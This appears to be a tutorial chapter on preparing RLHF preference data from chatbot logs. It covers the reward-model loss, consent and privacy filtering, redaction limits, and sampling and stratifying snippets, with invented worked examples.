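# Preparing preference data from chat logs for reinforcement learning from human feedback

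## What preference data is and how a reward model learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same message and marks the better one. Preference data is a collection of such comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learns from this data to give any response a numerical score. The first model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, then generates responses, and training shifts it towards the kind that scores high.

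Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of scores, and people are too slow and expensive to provide them all, so a reward model is trained to do the scoring. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that they had to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude to make the idea practical. The reward model learns from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

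### From a chat log to a label

Some projects hire people to chat with a model and judge its replies as they go. Others start from a chat log, the stored record of conversations between users and a deployed chatbot. In one invented entry, a user asks for a packing list for three days in Lisbon in March. The chatbot returns thirty items under six headings. The user replies that she has only a small backpack and wants something shorter. The chatbot cuts the list to twelve items, and she thanks it and leaves.

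To turn this into data, somebody picks one of the user's messages, say the second, and cuts the conversation off there. What remains is a snippet: the first request, the long list and the complaint about the backpack. The later reply and the thanks drop out. (The thanks is a user signal, something users do in the product that may show what they thought of a response.)

Two candidate responses to the snippet make a comparison pair. Suppose response A lists ten things that fit in a small backpack, and response B lists eight, including hiking boots and a hair dryer. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge responses, reads the snippet and both responses and picks A. That judgment is the preference label, and it makes A the chosen response and B the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred A to B. Response A may omit the rain jacket, and Lambert notes that a model can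 still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

The whole route from log to reward model runs like this:

1. Decide which conversations the project may use, given consent, privacy and safety.
2. Sample snippets from the conversations that remain.
3. Produce the candidate responses. If the current policy or a very recent version of it writes them, they count as near-policy data.
4. Put a question about each pair to a labeller, which can be an annotator or a model labeller (a language model or reward model that judges in a person's place).
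5. Measure agreement on an overlap set, the pairs that several annotators deliberately receive. Labels can differ through label noise, where a labeller with more care and full information would have answered otherwise, or through real disagreement, where careful labellers want different things from a response.
6. Look for bad labels, partly with gold items (pairs with an answer settled in advance, mixed into the work to test annotators), and keep some labelled pairs out of training as a held-out set for testing the reward model.
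7. Train the reward model on the rest.

Teams often go round this loop several times, with new responses from each new policy.

### The formula and the loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model that already wrote summaries and added a randomly initialized layer that outputs a single number. This number is the score r for a given snippet and response.

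A labeller never supplies such a number, only a choice between two responses, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a wider gap moves the prediction closer to 0% or 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

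Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The logarithm is the natural one. Say the reward model currently gives response A from the Lisbon example a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap of 1 predicts that 73% of judgments will favour A. If the label does favour A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the label is the other way round, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The same sums for other gaps:

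| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each label also widens or narrows the gap, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave that label. At a gap of 1, a label for A widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with strength 0.73. This is why a wrong label on a clear-cut pair does so much damage. If 100 annotators judged the Lisbon pair and 73 chose A, the gap would settle at 1, where the two effects cancel (73 × 0.27 is about equal to 27 × 0.73). The score gap is therefore an estimate of the log odds that a labeller prefers A. In real projects, most pairs have only one label, so the reward model can only arrive at something like 73% by fitting many similar pairs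 with conflicting labels.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the formula by comparing its predicted percentages with annotators' actual choices on held-out pairs. The predictions matched very closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the model predicted.

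That is good evidence about the kinds of response the reward model trained on, but much weaker evidence about other kinds. In one test pair from Bai and colleagues, the better answer is an admission of not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the worse one is a polished explanation with errors. Their reward models scored the polished one much higher. This may be partly because people had written both answers, while the models had trained only on machine-written ones. But the annotators who labelled the training data also did little fact-checking, and a reward model has no source of truth beyond the labels. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the summarisation work, calls the reward model a proxy for human preferences and reports that pushing a policy too hard towards high scores eventually makes its summaries worse.

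### Why scores do not compare across snippets

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the Lisbon responses scored 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1, the prediction would still be 73% and the loss would still be 0.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to all the scores for one snippet therefore does not change the fit, and the constant can be different for every snippet. So an answer about tax law that scores 5 is not necessarily better than the better packing list, which scores 2.

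Developers set the zero point of the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. This shift is the same for the whole dataset, so it doesn't remove the separate offset of each snippet.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much those offsets matter. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, all with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction cannot change which response to a given prompt comes first, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The average human rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points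 for all six of the main reward models they tested.

The raw scores carried some usable information across prompts. Selections by raw score averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random pick. Three of the six models had trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not teach comparison across prompts, so their ability to do it is presumably a side effect of one network scoring every prompt with the same weights. Direct training can do better. In matched runs, a model that also learned the average rating of each prompt's responses selected a set rated 0.18 points higher than a Bradley-Terry model did. Anyone who uses a reward model to find the chatbot's worst replies in a chat log is relying on this side effect to compare scores across prompts.

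### Where the method came from and where it stands

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues built on earlier language work and applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT and widened the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, on some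 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to open-ended chat. Their annotators held the conversations themselves and picked one of two responses at every turn, and in the last part of the project the team retrained its models roughly every week.

Of these, InstructGPT is the most similar to working from chat logs, since many of its prompts came from real users. It shares a weakness with logs, which Ouyang and colleagues point out: an annotator who did not write the prompt has to guess what its author wanted. Bai's annotators did not have to guess because they wrote their own prompts.

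In 2026, developers use two other sources of reward alongside preference data. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, they often use the result of that check as the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that skipped RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt in its training set, and a reward model would only have added noise. For tasks without such a check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of feedback. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A language model typically grades a response on each criterion and combines the grades into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on how well that model grades.

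A team can use RLHF without collecting labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but uses a published reward model and takes only the prompts from an older preference dataset. Teams that do collect human labels publish little about how they do it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so much of the public evidence on how to make such data comes from a few older papers and datasets.

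### An invented project

A made-up example will make the later choices concrete. A company has a log of 1,000,000 conversations with its chatbot and wants to train a reward model on human judgments. Every number in the table is invented.

| Stage of the invented project | Number |
|---|---|
| Conversations in the chat log | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations eligible for use | 600,000 |
| Conversations left after removing near-duplicates | 200,000 |
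| Snippets drawn, with one comparison pair each | 10,000 |
| Pairs that one annotator judges | 8,000 |
| Pairs that three annotators judge (the overlap set) | 2,000 |
| Human judgments in total | 14,000 |

The total is 8,000 plus three times 2,000, or 14,000 judgments. The company could have used them to label 14,000 different pairs once each, but it gives up 4,000 of those pairs to measure how often its annotators agree. The invented dataset is small by published standards. Bai and colleagues had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in their first batch alone. Even if every snippet comes from a different conversation, 99 out of 100 conversations in the log never reach an annotator.

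## Deciding which conversations may be used: consent, privacy and safety filters

Before judging which conversations would make good training data, a company has to drop the chats it promised not to train on, remove personal details from the rest, and decide what to do with conversations about suicide, weapons or abuse. In the invented project, these steps reduce 1,000,000 conversations to 600,000. The breakdown below, also invented, counts each conversation at the first step that removes it.

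| Reason for removal (invented) | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Business or API account | 150,000 | 850,000 |
| Training setting off, or a temporary chat | 170,000 | 680,000 |
| User deleted the conversation | 20,000 | 660,000 |
| Dangerous or distressing content, sent to a separate queue | 20,000 | 640,000 |
| Too much personal detail to mask | 40,000 | 600,000 |

### Settings and account types

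OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on some consumer chats and let users opt out, but the exceptions differ. OpenAI's terms are in *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's main rules are in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and *Is my data used for model training?* Google's are in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in June 2026, and in the privacy questions and answers on the same page, updated in August 2026.

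| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default for Free, Plus and Pro | User chooses whether to allow training | "Keep Activity" |
| Private mode | Temporary chats: no training | Incognito chats: no training | Temporary chats: no training |
| Business use | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API excluded by default | Separate commercial terms | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
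| Thumbs up or down | Whole conversation may go to training, even after an opt-out | Company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| Safety exception | Some cybersecurity sessions, even after an opt-out | Flagged chats can train safeguards models | Reviewers may still read chats to protect users and the public |

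Under these terms, the filter must check the user's opt-out setting at the time of each conversation, so one yes-or-no field per user is not enough. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so a chat from March can stay eligible after its author opts out in June. For linked teen accounts, a parent may control the setting.

Deletion requests are harder to honour. Anthropic promises to leave deleted conversations out of future training. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. This hides the user's identity from reviewers, but Google can no longer tell which copies belong to a user who deletes their chats.

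It is unclear how much consent a default setting expresses. The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls the companies' opt-outs deliberately complex and argues that people who cannot afford premium subscriptions must accept training to get access. The second claim is too strong for ChatGPT today, since free users can turn training off, although business customers are excluded by default. In a related field, *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined websites that opt out of AI training and found that a single platform's default produced about three quarters of the opt-outs on the study's Czech and Slovak lists. The 600,000 eligible conversations in the invented project may likewise reflect the design of the settings page more than what users wanted.

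### Project Lily

The best public account of what happens to eligible chats comes from a leak. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and judge the chatbot's replies. The project, called "Project Lily" internally, is separate from the safety reviews that OpenAI had already announced for users who seem to be planning to hurt others.

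A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. The weak point of labelling other people's prompts is that contractors have to guess what the user wanted, and writing the summary at least makes them spell out that guess. The instruction guides call for accurate help in a clear and suitably warm style. Other documents show contractors training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

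Contractors do not see usernames, but above some prompts they see a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where they may live. The summary can help a contractor judge a personalised answer, but it also reveals facts from outside the conversation under review, possibly including some the user never chose to save. Zafar and Zannettou studied 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a user request. About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it.

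The guide tells contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises safety concerns. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, its model for detecting and removing personal information. The company acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through.

Cox's account rests on leaked documents and unnamed workers. Cox saw several real prompts but quoted none, to protect sources, so outsiders cannot judge how revealing a typical one is. The central claim still looks solid, because OpenAI's reply about filtering conversations before they reach contractors implies that contractors read them. Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does, and Google's privacy page describes reviewers who assess Gemini's responses and suggest better ones. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors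 on its personalisation projects may see certain personal information.

Users may not know that people read their chats. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that the company pointed to a help page only after publication. Constantin also cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, under which a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The case did not concern OpenAI, but if that reading carries over to chatbots, a company must tell users about its contractors even if the contractors cannot see usernames.

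### How redaction works

The simplest redaction tools use rules, such as patterns that match anything shaped like an email address or a card number. These rules run quickly, but they can't cover every surname. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which compares several designs, notes that trained tools such as Microsoft's Presidio can find names no one has listed, but they take more computing time. Many systems therefore combine rules with a trained tagger, a model that labels each piece of text as personal or not.

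Privacy Filter is such a tagger, and OpenAI has published a downloadable version. It looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each one for 33 possible labels. One label means "not personal", and the other 32 combine the eight categories with four positions (the beginning, inside or end of an item, or an item one token long). A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the mask covers "Maya Chen" and not just "Maya". Human escalation comes last, after the contractor has already read whatever the filter missed.

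Two figures describe such a filter. Recall is the share of personal details it catches, and precision is the share of masked text that really was personal. On a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter reached 98% recall and 94% precision. The model card by OpenAI (2026) also reports a harder test on short English sentences, with or without a clue such as "my home landline number":

| Position of the clue | Recall, all categories | Recall, phone numbers | Recall, addresses |
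|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detail | 86% | 92% | 41% |
| After the detail | 71% | 57% | 37% |
| No clue | 58% | 32% | 21% |

The bottom row matters because people in a chat often type a number without saying what it is. OpenAI says that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, or mask too much or too little when context is short. The model card also lists unusual personal names, regional naming conventions and initials as likely misses.

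*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested name redaction for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges without seeing a suspect's race. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases. This test, run by the developers of a competing tool, does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 98%, because the two figures count different things. If a filter catches each name with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in a file with 50 names is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In a conversation with ten personal details, it is about 18%. Contractors read whole conversations, so the share of conversations with at least one miss is the relevant measure. Neither result measures Project Lily directly, since OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally and has not published its error rate there.

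Privacy filters can miss personal information and also remove text that is not personal. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) re-examined tutoring chats that a data provider had already redacted. It found 201 messages that still contained personal information, mostly names. More than 99% of the items the provider's system had masked as driving-licence numbers were not personal, and neither were 93% of those masked as phone numbers. In maths tutoring, such masking may remove numbers needed to understand the problem.

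### A redaction that ruins the question

Take an invented message:

> I'm Priya Raman. My landlord, Colm Doyle, wrote on 20 October telling me to be out by 2 December. My contract says he owes me 60 days' notice. Has he given me enough?

Response A tells her no, because he has given her 43 days. Response B tells her yes, because he has given her 73. An annotator with a calendar can check that A is right. After a filter has masked the names and dates, the annotator sees this:

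> I'm PERSON. My landlord, PERSON, wrote on DATE telling me to be out by DATE. My contract says he owes me 60 days' notice. Has he given me enough?

With the dates masked, the annotator can't check the arithmetic and, because both responses look competent, has to guess or go by style. If the annotator picks B because it is friendlier, the reward model learns from a label that favors a wrong answer about an eviction. Generating the responses from the masked text would not help much, since two sensible responses would both ask for the dates, and the pair would no longer test arithmetic.

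Privacy filters can redact too much. In OpenAI's own demonstration, Privacy Filter masks the date of a product launch, which is unlikely to identify a private person. The model card warns that excess redaction can remove context that reviewers need.

Replacing the details works better here than blanking them. *SurrogateShield* (2026) develops this approach, using invented stand-ins for real identifiers. Priya Raman could become Anna Novak, and both dates could move nine days later, to 29 October and 11 December. The gap would still be 43 days, and A would still be right. Shifting dates would fail if the answer depended on a public holiday or on the day a new law took effect, so someone still has to check that the altered question has the same answer. An "unable to judge" option would at least stop annotators from giving a damaged snippet a confident label.

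### Why a life story stays identifiable

A conversation can identify a user even if it contains no name, number or address to mask. If a user mentions across twenty messages that she is the only midwife on a small island, that her husband coaches the school swimming team and that she is thinking of leaving him, many people on the island could identify her.

Taggers are badly suited to this problem because they look for separate items. *CAMP* (2026) points out that Presidio processes each message with no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot notice details accumulating across them. Privacy Filter accepts long texts but also struggles to connect distant passages. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and reveals the number much later. The further apart the two statements were, the more often the filter missed the number.

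Identifying a speaker no longer requires someone who knows them. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used a language model with web search on a public set of interviews with scientists whose names had been removed. The model could often find the paper under discussion by matching project details to publications, and could sometimes find the only person who fitted. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with ordinary workers, and a first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them, or 9.9%. These identities were not confirmed, and repeated runs could give different names. The rate for chat logs could also be quite different, because the interviews were about people's work, which often leaves a public record, while many chats aren't about anything specific.

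*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes making searchable details vaguer while preserving the main topic. The midwife might be described as a health worker in a small community. That would work for a question about divorce, but it would remove necessary details from one about getting cover for a birth when the ferry is cancelled. In the invented project, 40,000 conversations fail at this step because any change that would hide the person would also remove the substance of the question.

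### Dangerous and distressing conversations

A safety filter usually gives each conversation a risk score and sets aside those above a threshold. Trained staff can then handle these under separate rules. Deleting them all would spare annotators from reading them, but the reward model would have no examples of a good reply to someone in crisis, and the chatbot still has to answer such messages.

Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has not allowed ordinary training. OpenAI makes a similar exception for sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. Permission to build a misuse detector does not by itself allow a company to show annotators a distressing chat, so the separate queue needs a record of the purpose for which the company may use each conversation.

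### What the reward model never learns about

The 400,000 missing conversations are not a random sample. Excluding business accounts removes whole kinds of office work. People who turn training off may be more careful about privacy, or have more to hide. Privacy and safety filters disproportionately remove conversations about health, law, money and family trouble. Also, under OpenAI's and Google's terms, conversations from people who have opted out can be used if they rate them thumbs up or down, so the log may include mainly the conversations these users felt strongly enough to rate.

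*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots. Its preference data has a similar gap, even without a filter. Users know that the site may publish their prompts, so they are often reluctant to submit confidential or work-related ones. As a result, the data contains few prompts about law, healthcare or internal administration.

For example, suppose 50,000 of the million conversations are about health, and the first cut removes 40,000 of them. Health falls from 5% of the log to 1.7% of the eligible conversations, so a proportional draw of 10,000 snippets contains about 167 on health instead of 500.

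The smaller sample is the lesser trouble. Say the more cautious of two responses would win on 40% of the health snippets that survive, which tend to be mild, and on 60% of those that the filters removed. The error in the surviving data is:

error = share removed × (rate among survivors − rate among removed) = 0.8 × (40% − 60%) = −16 points

The true rate is 56%, but the estimate from the labels is 40%. Collecting more labels on the remaining conversations would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 56%. Stratified sampling, which sets a quota for each topic, could bring the count back to 500, but it would still draw from the mild cases.

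*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) describes the most extreme form of exclusion, that of people who never use chatbots and so leave no logs. It suggests giving more weight to under-represented groups and recruiting non-users directly. Weighting can help with occasional users, but not with groups that have no conversations in the data. Where filters have removed all the chats on a topic, a company can pay people to write realistic prompts, as Bai and colleagues did for their whole dataset, or ask users for specific permission to use a sensitive chat. To decide which gaps to fill, it needs to count the removed chats by reason and, if its terms allow it to classify them, by topic.

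## Sampling the snippets to be labelled

The invented project has 600,000 eligible conversations and a budget for 10,000 snippets, so it can use one conversation in 60. The simplest method is to draw conversations at random. The sample would be representative of the traffic, but many of the labels would add very little to the reward model's training, because people often ask chatbots the same things.

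WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, contains many repetitive or unclear prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with more than 250,000 of its prompts and removed around 70,000 that began with the same template, which asks the chatbot to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A random draw of 10,000 from the original pool would contain roughly 2,700 versions of this one task. Two language models also graded a sample of WildChat prompts, and both put 22.9% of them in the two lowest grades. Many of these were fragments of stories, film scripts or code with no clear question.

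Heavy users cause a similar problem. If one person's script produced 6,000 of the 600,000 conversations, a random draw would include about 100 of them. Other prompts are too easy. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Are you an AI assistant?", which a chatbot answers in nearly the same way every time, so an annotator has nothing to choose between. The reward model also learns little, because raising the score of one response and lowering that of a near-identical one mostly cancel out.

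### Meta's curation pipeline

The most detailed recent account of how a company samples its own chat log comes from Meta. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained it for engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat. A reply that keeps someone chatting is not always the better reply, so the results may not carry over to a general assistant. The sampling procedure is much less tied to that goal. It has three phases:

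1. **Filtering.** Privacy and safety checks remove conversations, as in the previous section.
2. **Diversity sampling.** A model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering step then prunes prompts whose embeddings are close together. The pipeline keeps a fixed proportion of the data, which Meta has not published.
3. **Constraint-based adjustment.** Stratified sampling brings the mix into line with either the original traffic or a target that the team has set.

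The third phase uses these constraints and checks:

| Dimension | Rule or measure | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| First turns | At least 10% of samples | First impressions matter |
| Character | At most 3% of conversations for any one character | Stops popular characters from dominating |
| Locale and language | Region and language of the user | Coverage of the user population |
| Job to be done | What the user is trying to achieve | Match to real uses |
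| Conversation depth | From welcome messages to long-running chats | Serves both new and habitual users |
| Prompt quality | How well the model understands the prompt and responds | Clearer training signals |
| Prompt difficulty | Derived from reward-model scores | Keeps some hard cases in the mix |

Only the first two rows have published limits. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement, but each release changed many things at once, and no experiment isolates the effect of the curation. The pipeline is best read as a checklist from a team that had to curate data repeatedly at scale.

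### Removing near-duplicates

Exact copies take little compute to find, so they should be removed first. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports that 712 of the 4,275 prompts that had passed earlier filters were exact duplicates and only 192 more were near-duplicates. Those prompts came from existing datasets, so the ratio is probably different in a raw chat log.

Finding near-duplicates requires embeddings. "How long do I boil an egg?" and "egg boiling time??" share few words, but their embeddings should be close. Comparing every pair among 600,000 conversations would take about 180 billion comparisons, so projects first cluster the embeddings and compare conversations only within each cluster. They then keep one or a few conversations from each group of near-duplicates.

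Removing near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two snippets must be to count as duplicates and what text to embed. "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" and "Can I take paracetamol with alcohol?" are nearly the same sentence but have different answers, and a loose threshold would merge them. Someone should read a hundred or so pairs near the threshold before trusting it. If the tool embeds only the latest message, it will treat every "make it shorter" as a copy, even when one user wants a shorter packing list and another a shorter eulogy. The embedding needs to cover enough of the conversation to distinguish such requests.

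In the invented project, this step reduces 600,000 conversations to 200,000. It also removes the record of how many people asked each question, so a question that 5,000 people asked looks as rare as one that a single person asked. The project should therefore store the original size of each group so that it can still describe the original traffic later.

### Capping users and sources

Ouyang and colleagues used simpler methods for InstructGPT in 2022. They treated prompts that shared a long opening as duplicates, which would catch the Midjourney template but not the two egg questions. They also took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, or about 0.6% of the 33,000 prompts in their reward-model dataset.

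Meta's 3% limit applies to characters, and its published list of key constraints has no cap per user. A popular character may talk to thousands of people, and without a limit the reward model would learn mostly what makes a good reply in that character's voice. A user cap prevents one heavy user's topics and habits from taking up too much of the sample. A general chatbot needs the user cap, and it may also need a source cap if many conversations arrive through one custom assistant or one company's template. In a sample of 10,000 snippets, a 3% source cap would allow 300 from any one source.

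User IDs had another use in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues assigned whole users to the training, validation or test data, so their test prompts came only from customers whose prompts were not in training. If one person's near-identical requests had landed on both sides, the test would have been too easy. (A later section covers the separation of training and held-out data.)

### Strata and weights

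Even without duplicates and heavy users, a sample drawn in proportion to traffic contains few snippets of any rare kind. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of its prompts, and questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6%, which would be 260 snippets in a sample of 10,000.

Stratified sampling fixes this by setting a quota for each of several groups, called strata. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, used this method on two public collections of chat logs. It sampled general and science prompts from WildChat by topic and complexity, and coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT by language.

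It is tempting to stratify by everything at once. But ten languages, twelve topics and four bands of conversation depth make 480 combinations, or about 21 snippets each, and some combinations will be empty. A small project does better with a few broad strata and a check that no topic has vanished within them. The invented project uses three, and measures their share of traffic before it removes duplicates:

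| Stratum (invented) | Share of traffic | Share of sample | Snippets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to three user messages | 70% | 40% | 4,000 | 1.75 |
| English, longer conversations | 20% | 30% | 3,000 | 0.67 |
| All other languages | 10% | 30% | 3,000 | 0.33 |

The weight undoes the distortion:

weight = share of traffic / share of sample

For short English conversations, the weight is 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75. Multiplying the number of snippets in each stratum by that stratum's weight gives 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000, which match the original proportions.

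Suppose the finished reward model agrees with annotators on 75% of pairs in the first stratum, 65% in the second and 55% in the third. The plain average over the sample is 66%, but the figure to report for the whole product is the weighted average, 0.7 × 75 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.1 × 55 = 71%. Use of the weights is also necessary for any other estimate about overall traffic, such as how often users would prefer a new model or how many replies contain an error. Estimates for a single stratum do not need them, because every snippet in a stratum has the same weight.

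The project should normally leave the weights out of reward-model training. With them, a label on a short English chat would count more than five times as much as a label on a Polish one, which would defeat the purpose of buying 3,000 non-English labels. Leaving them out does not train the reward model to favour Polish, because it is trained only on comparisons between two responses to the same snippet. Annotators' preferences in one stratum could still affect scores in another. For example, if annotators of long conversations like brief replies, a reward model trained on many of their labels might also give lower scores to long answers to short questions. Training once with weights and once without, then comparing accuracy in each stratum, would show whether this happens.

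Oversampling has a price, which a standard approximation from survey statistics can estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the invented project this is about 7,200, so an overall estimate from its 10,000 weighted snippets is roughly as precise as one from 7,200 snippets drawn in proportion to traffic. Sampling 3,000 non-English snippets instead of 1,000 shrinks the margin of error for that stratum from about 3.1 percentage points to 1.8. This is worth the loss of overall precision if the company cares about users outside the English majority.

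These weights restore only the balance between strata. Within each stratum, common requests are still under-represented because the project removed their duplicates. To correct for this, the project would also have to weight each snippet by the size of its duplicate group.

### Where to cut and how much to show

A conversation with 20 user messages could yield 20 snippets, and the method of choosing among them changes the dataset. In a log with two conversations, one with a single user message and one with 49, picking a message at random from the whole log gives a 98% chance of landing in the long conversation. Picking a conversation first and then a message within it gives each conversation a 50% chance. For labelling, it is usually better to pick the conversation first and take only one snippet from it, since two snippets from the same chat share most of their text. If people tend to have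 long chats with a product, a minimum share for first turns, like Meta's 10%, keeps opening messages from becoming too rare in the dataset. Some messages are useless as cut points wherever they fall, such as "thanks, bye", because an annotator has little basis for comparing two replies to them.

Long histories cost money to read. If the average history adds three minutes to each of the 14,000 judgments, the project pays for 700 extra hours. But hiding the history can make the label worthless. In the Lisbon example, an annotator who sees only the request for something shorter won't know about the small backpack, and might choose the list with the hiking boots. For replies to logged conversations, Meta shows annotators the complete history, along with the character's name, traits and instructions. Its reward model also receives the history. A reward model cannot learn the reason for a choice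 if the reason is in text it never receives. To save money, a project should limit how many very long conversations it samples, but show those in full.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* instead keeps the users' messages but replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with newly generated ones. Annotators see only the new version and judge the last reply. This removes the old model's mistakes and mannerisms from the context, but the user's later messages may not fit the new replies. For example, if the regenerated Lisbon list has eight items, the user's complaint about its length no longer makes sense.

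Old mannerisms are a problem, though. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their model from overusing emojis by hiding all emojis from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, apparently because the model was imitating earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans up repeated phrases and broken formatting in its reinforcement-learning prompts. The same imitation could affect labelling. If the history is full of emojis, both candidate responses may be too, and the reward model can't learn from a choice between them that there are too many.

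It is less clear how much multi-turn snippets help. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots trained on preferences from single-turn and multi-turn contexts. The multi-turn data raised scores by 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, but did not raise them on single-turn benchmarks. *AIR* notes that current benchmarks barely test long conversations, so these results are weak evidence against using multi-turn snippets. A company whose users often send ten or more messages in a conversation needs labels from those later turns too.

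### Choosing difficult snippets

Labelling requests that a chatbot already handles well adds little, so teams look for requests it handles badly. A common shortcut is to generate several responses to each prompt, score them with an existing reward model, and keep the prompts with the lowest average scores. Nie and colleagues found that this over-represented roleplay and romance prompts fourfold.

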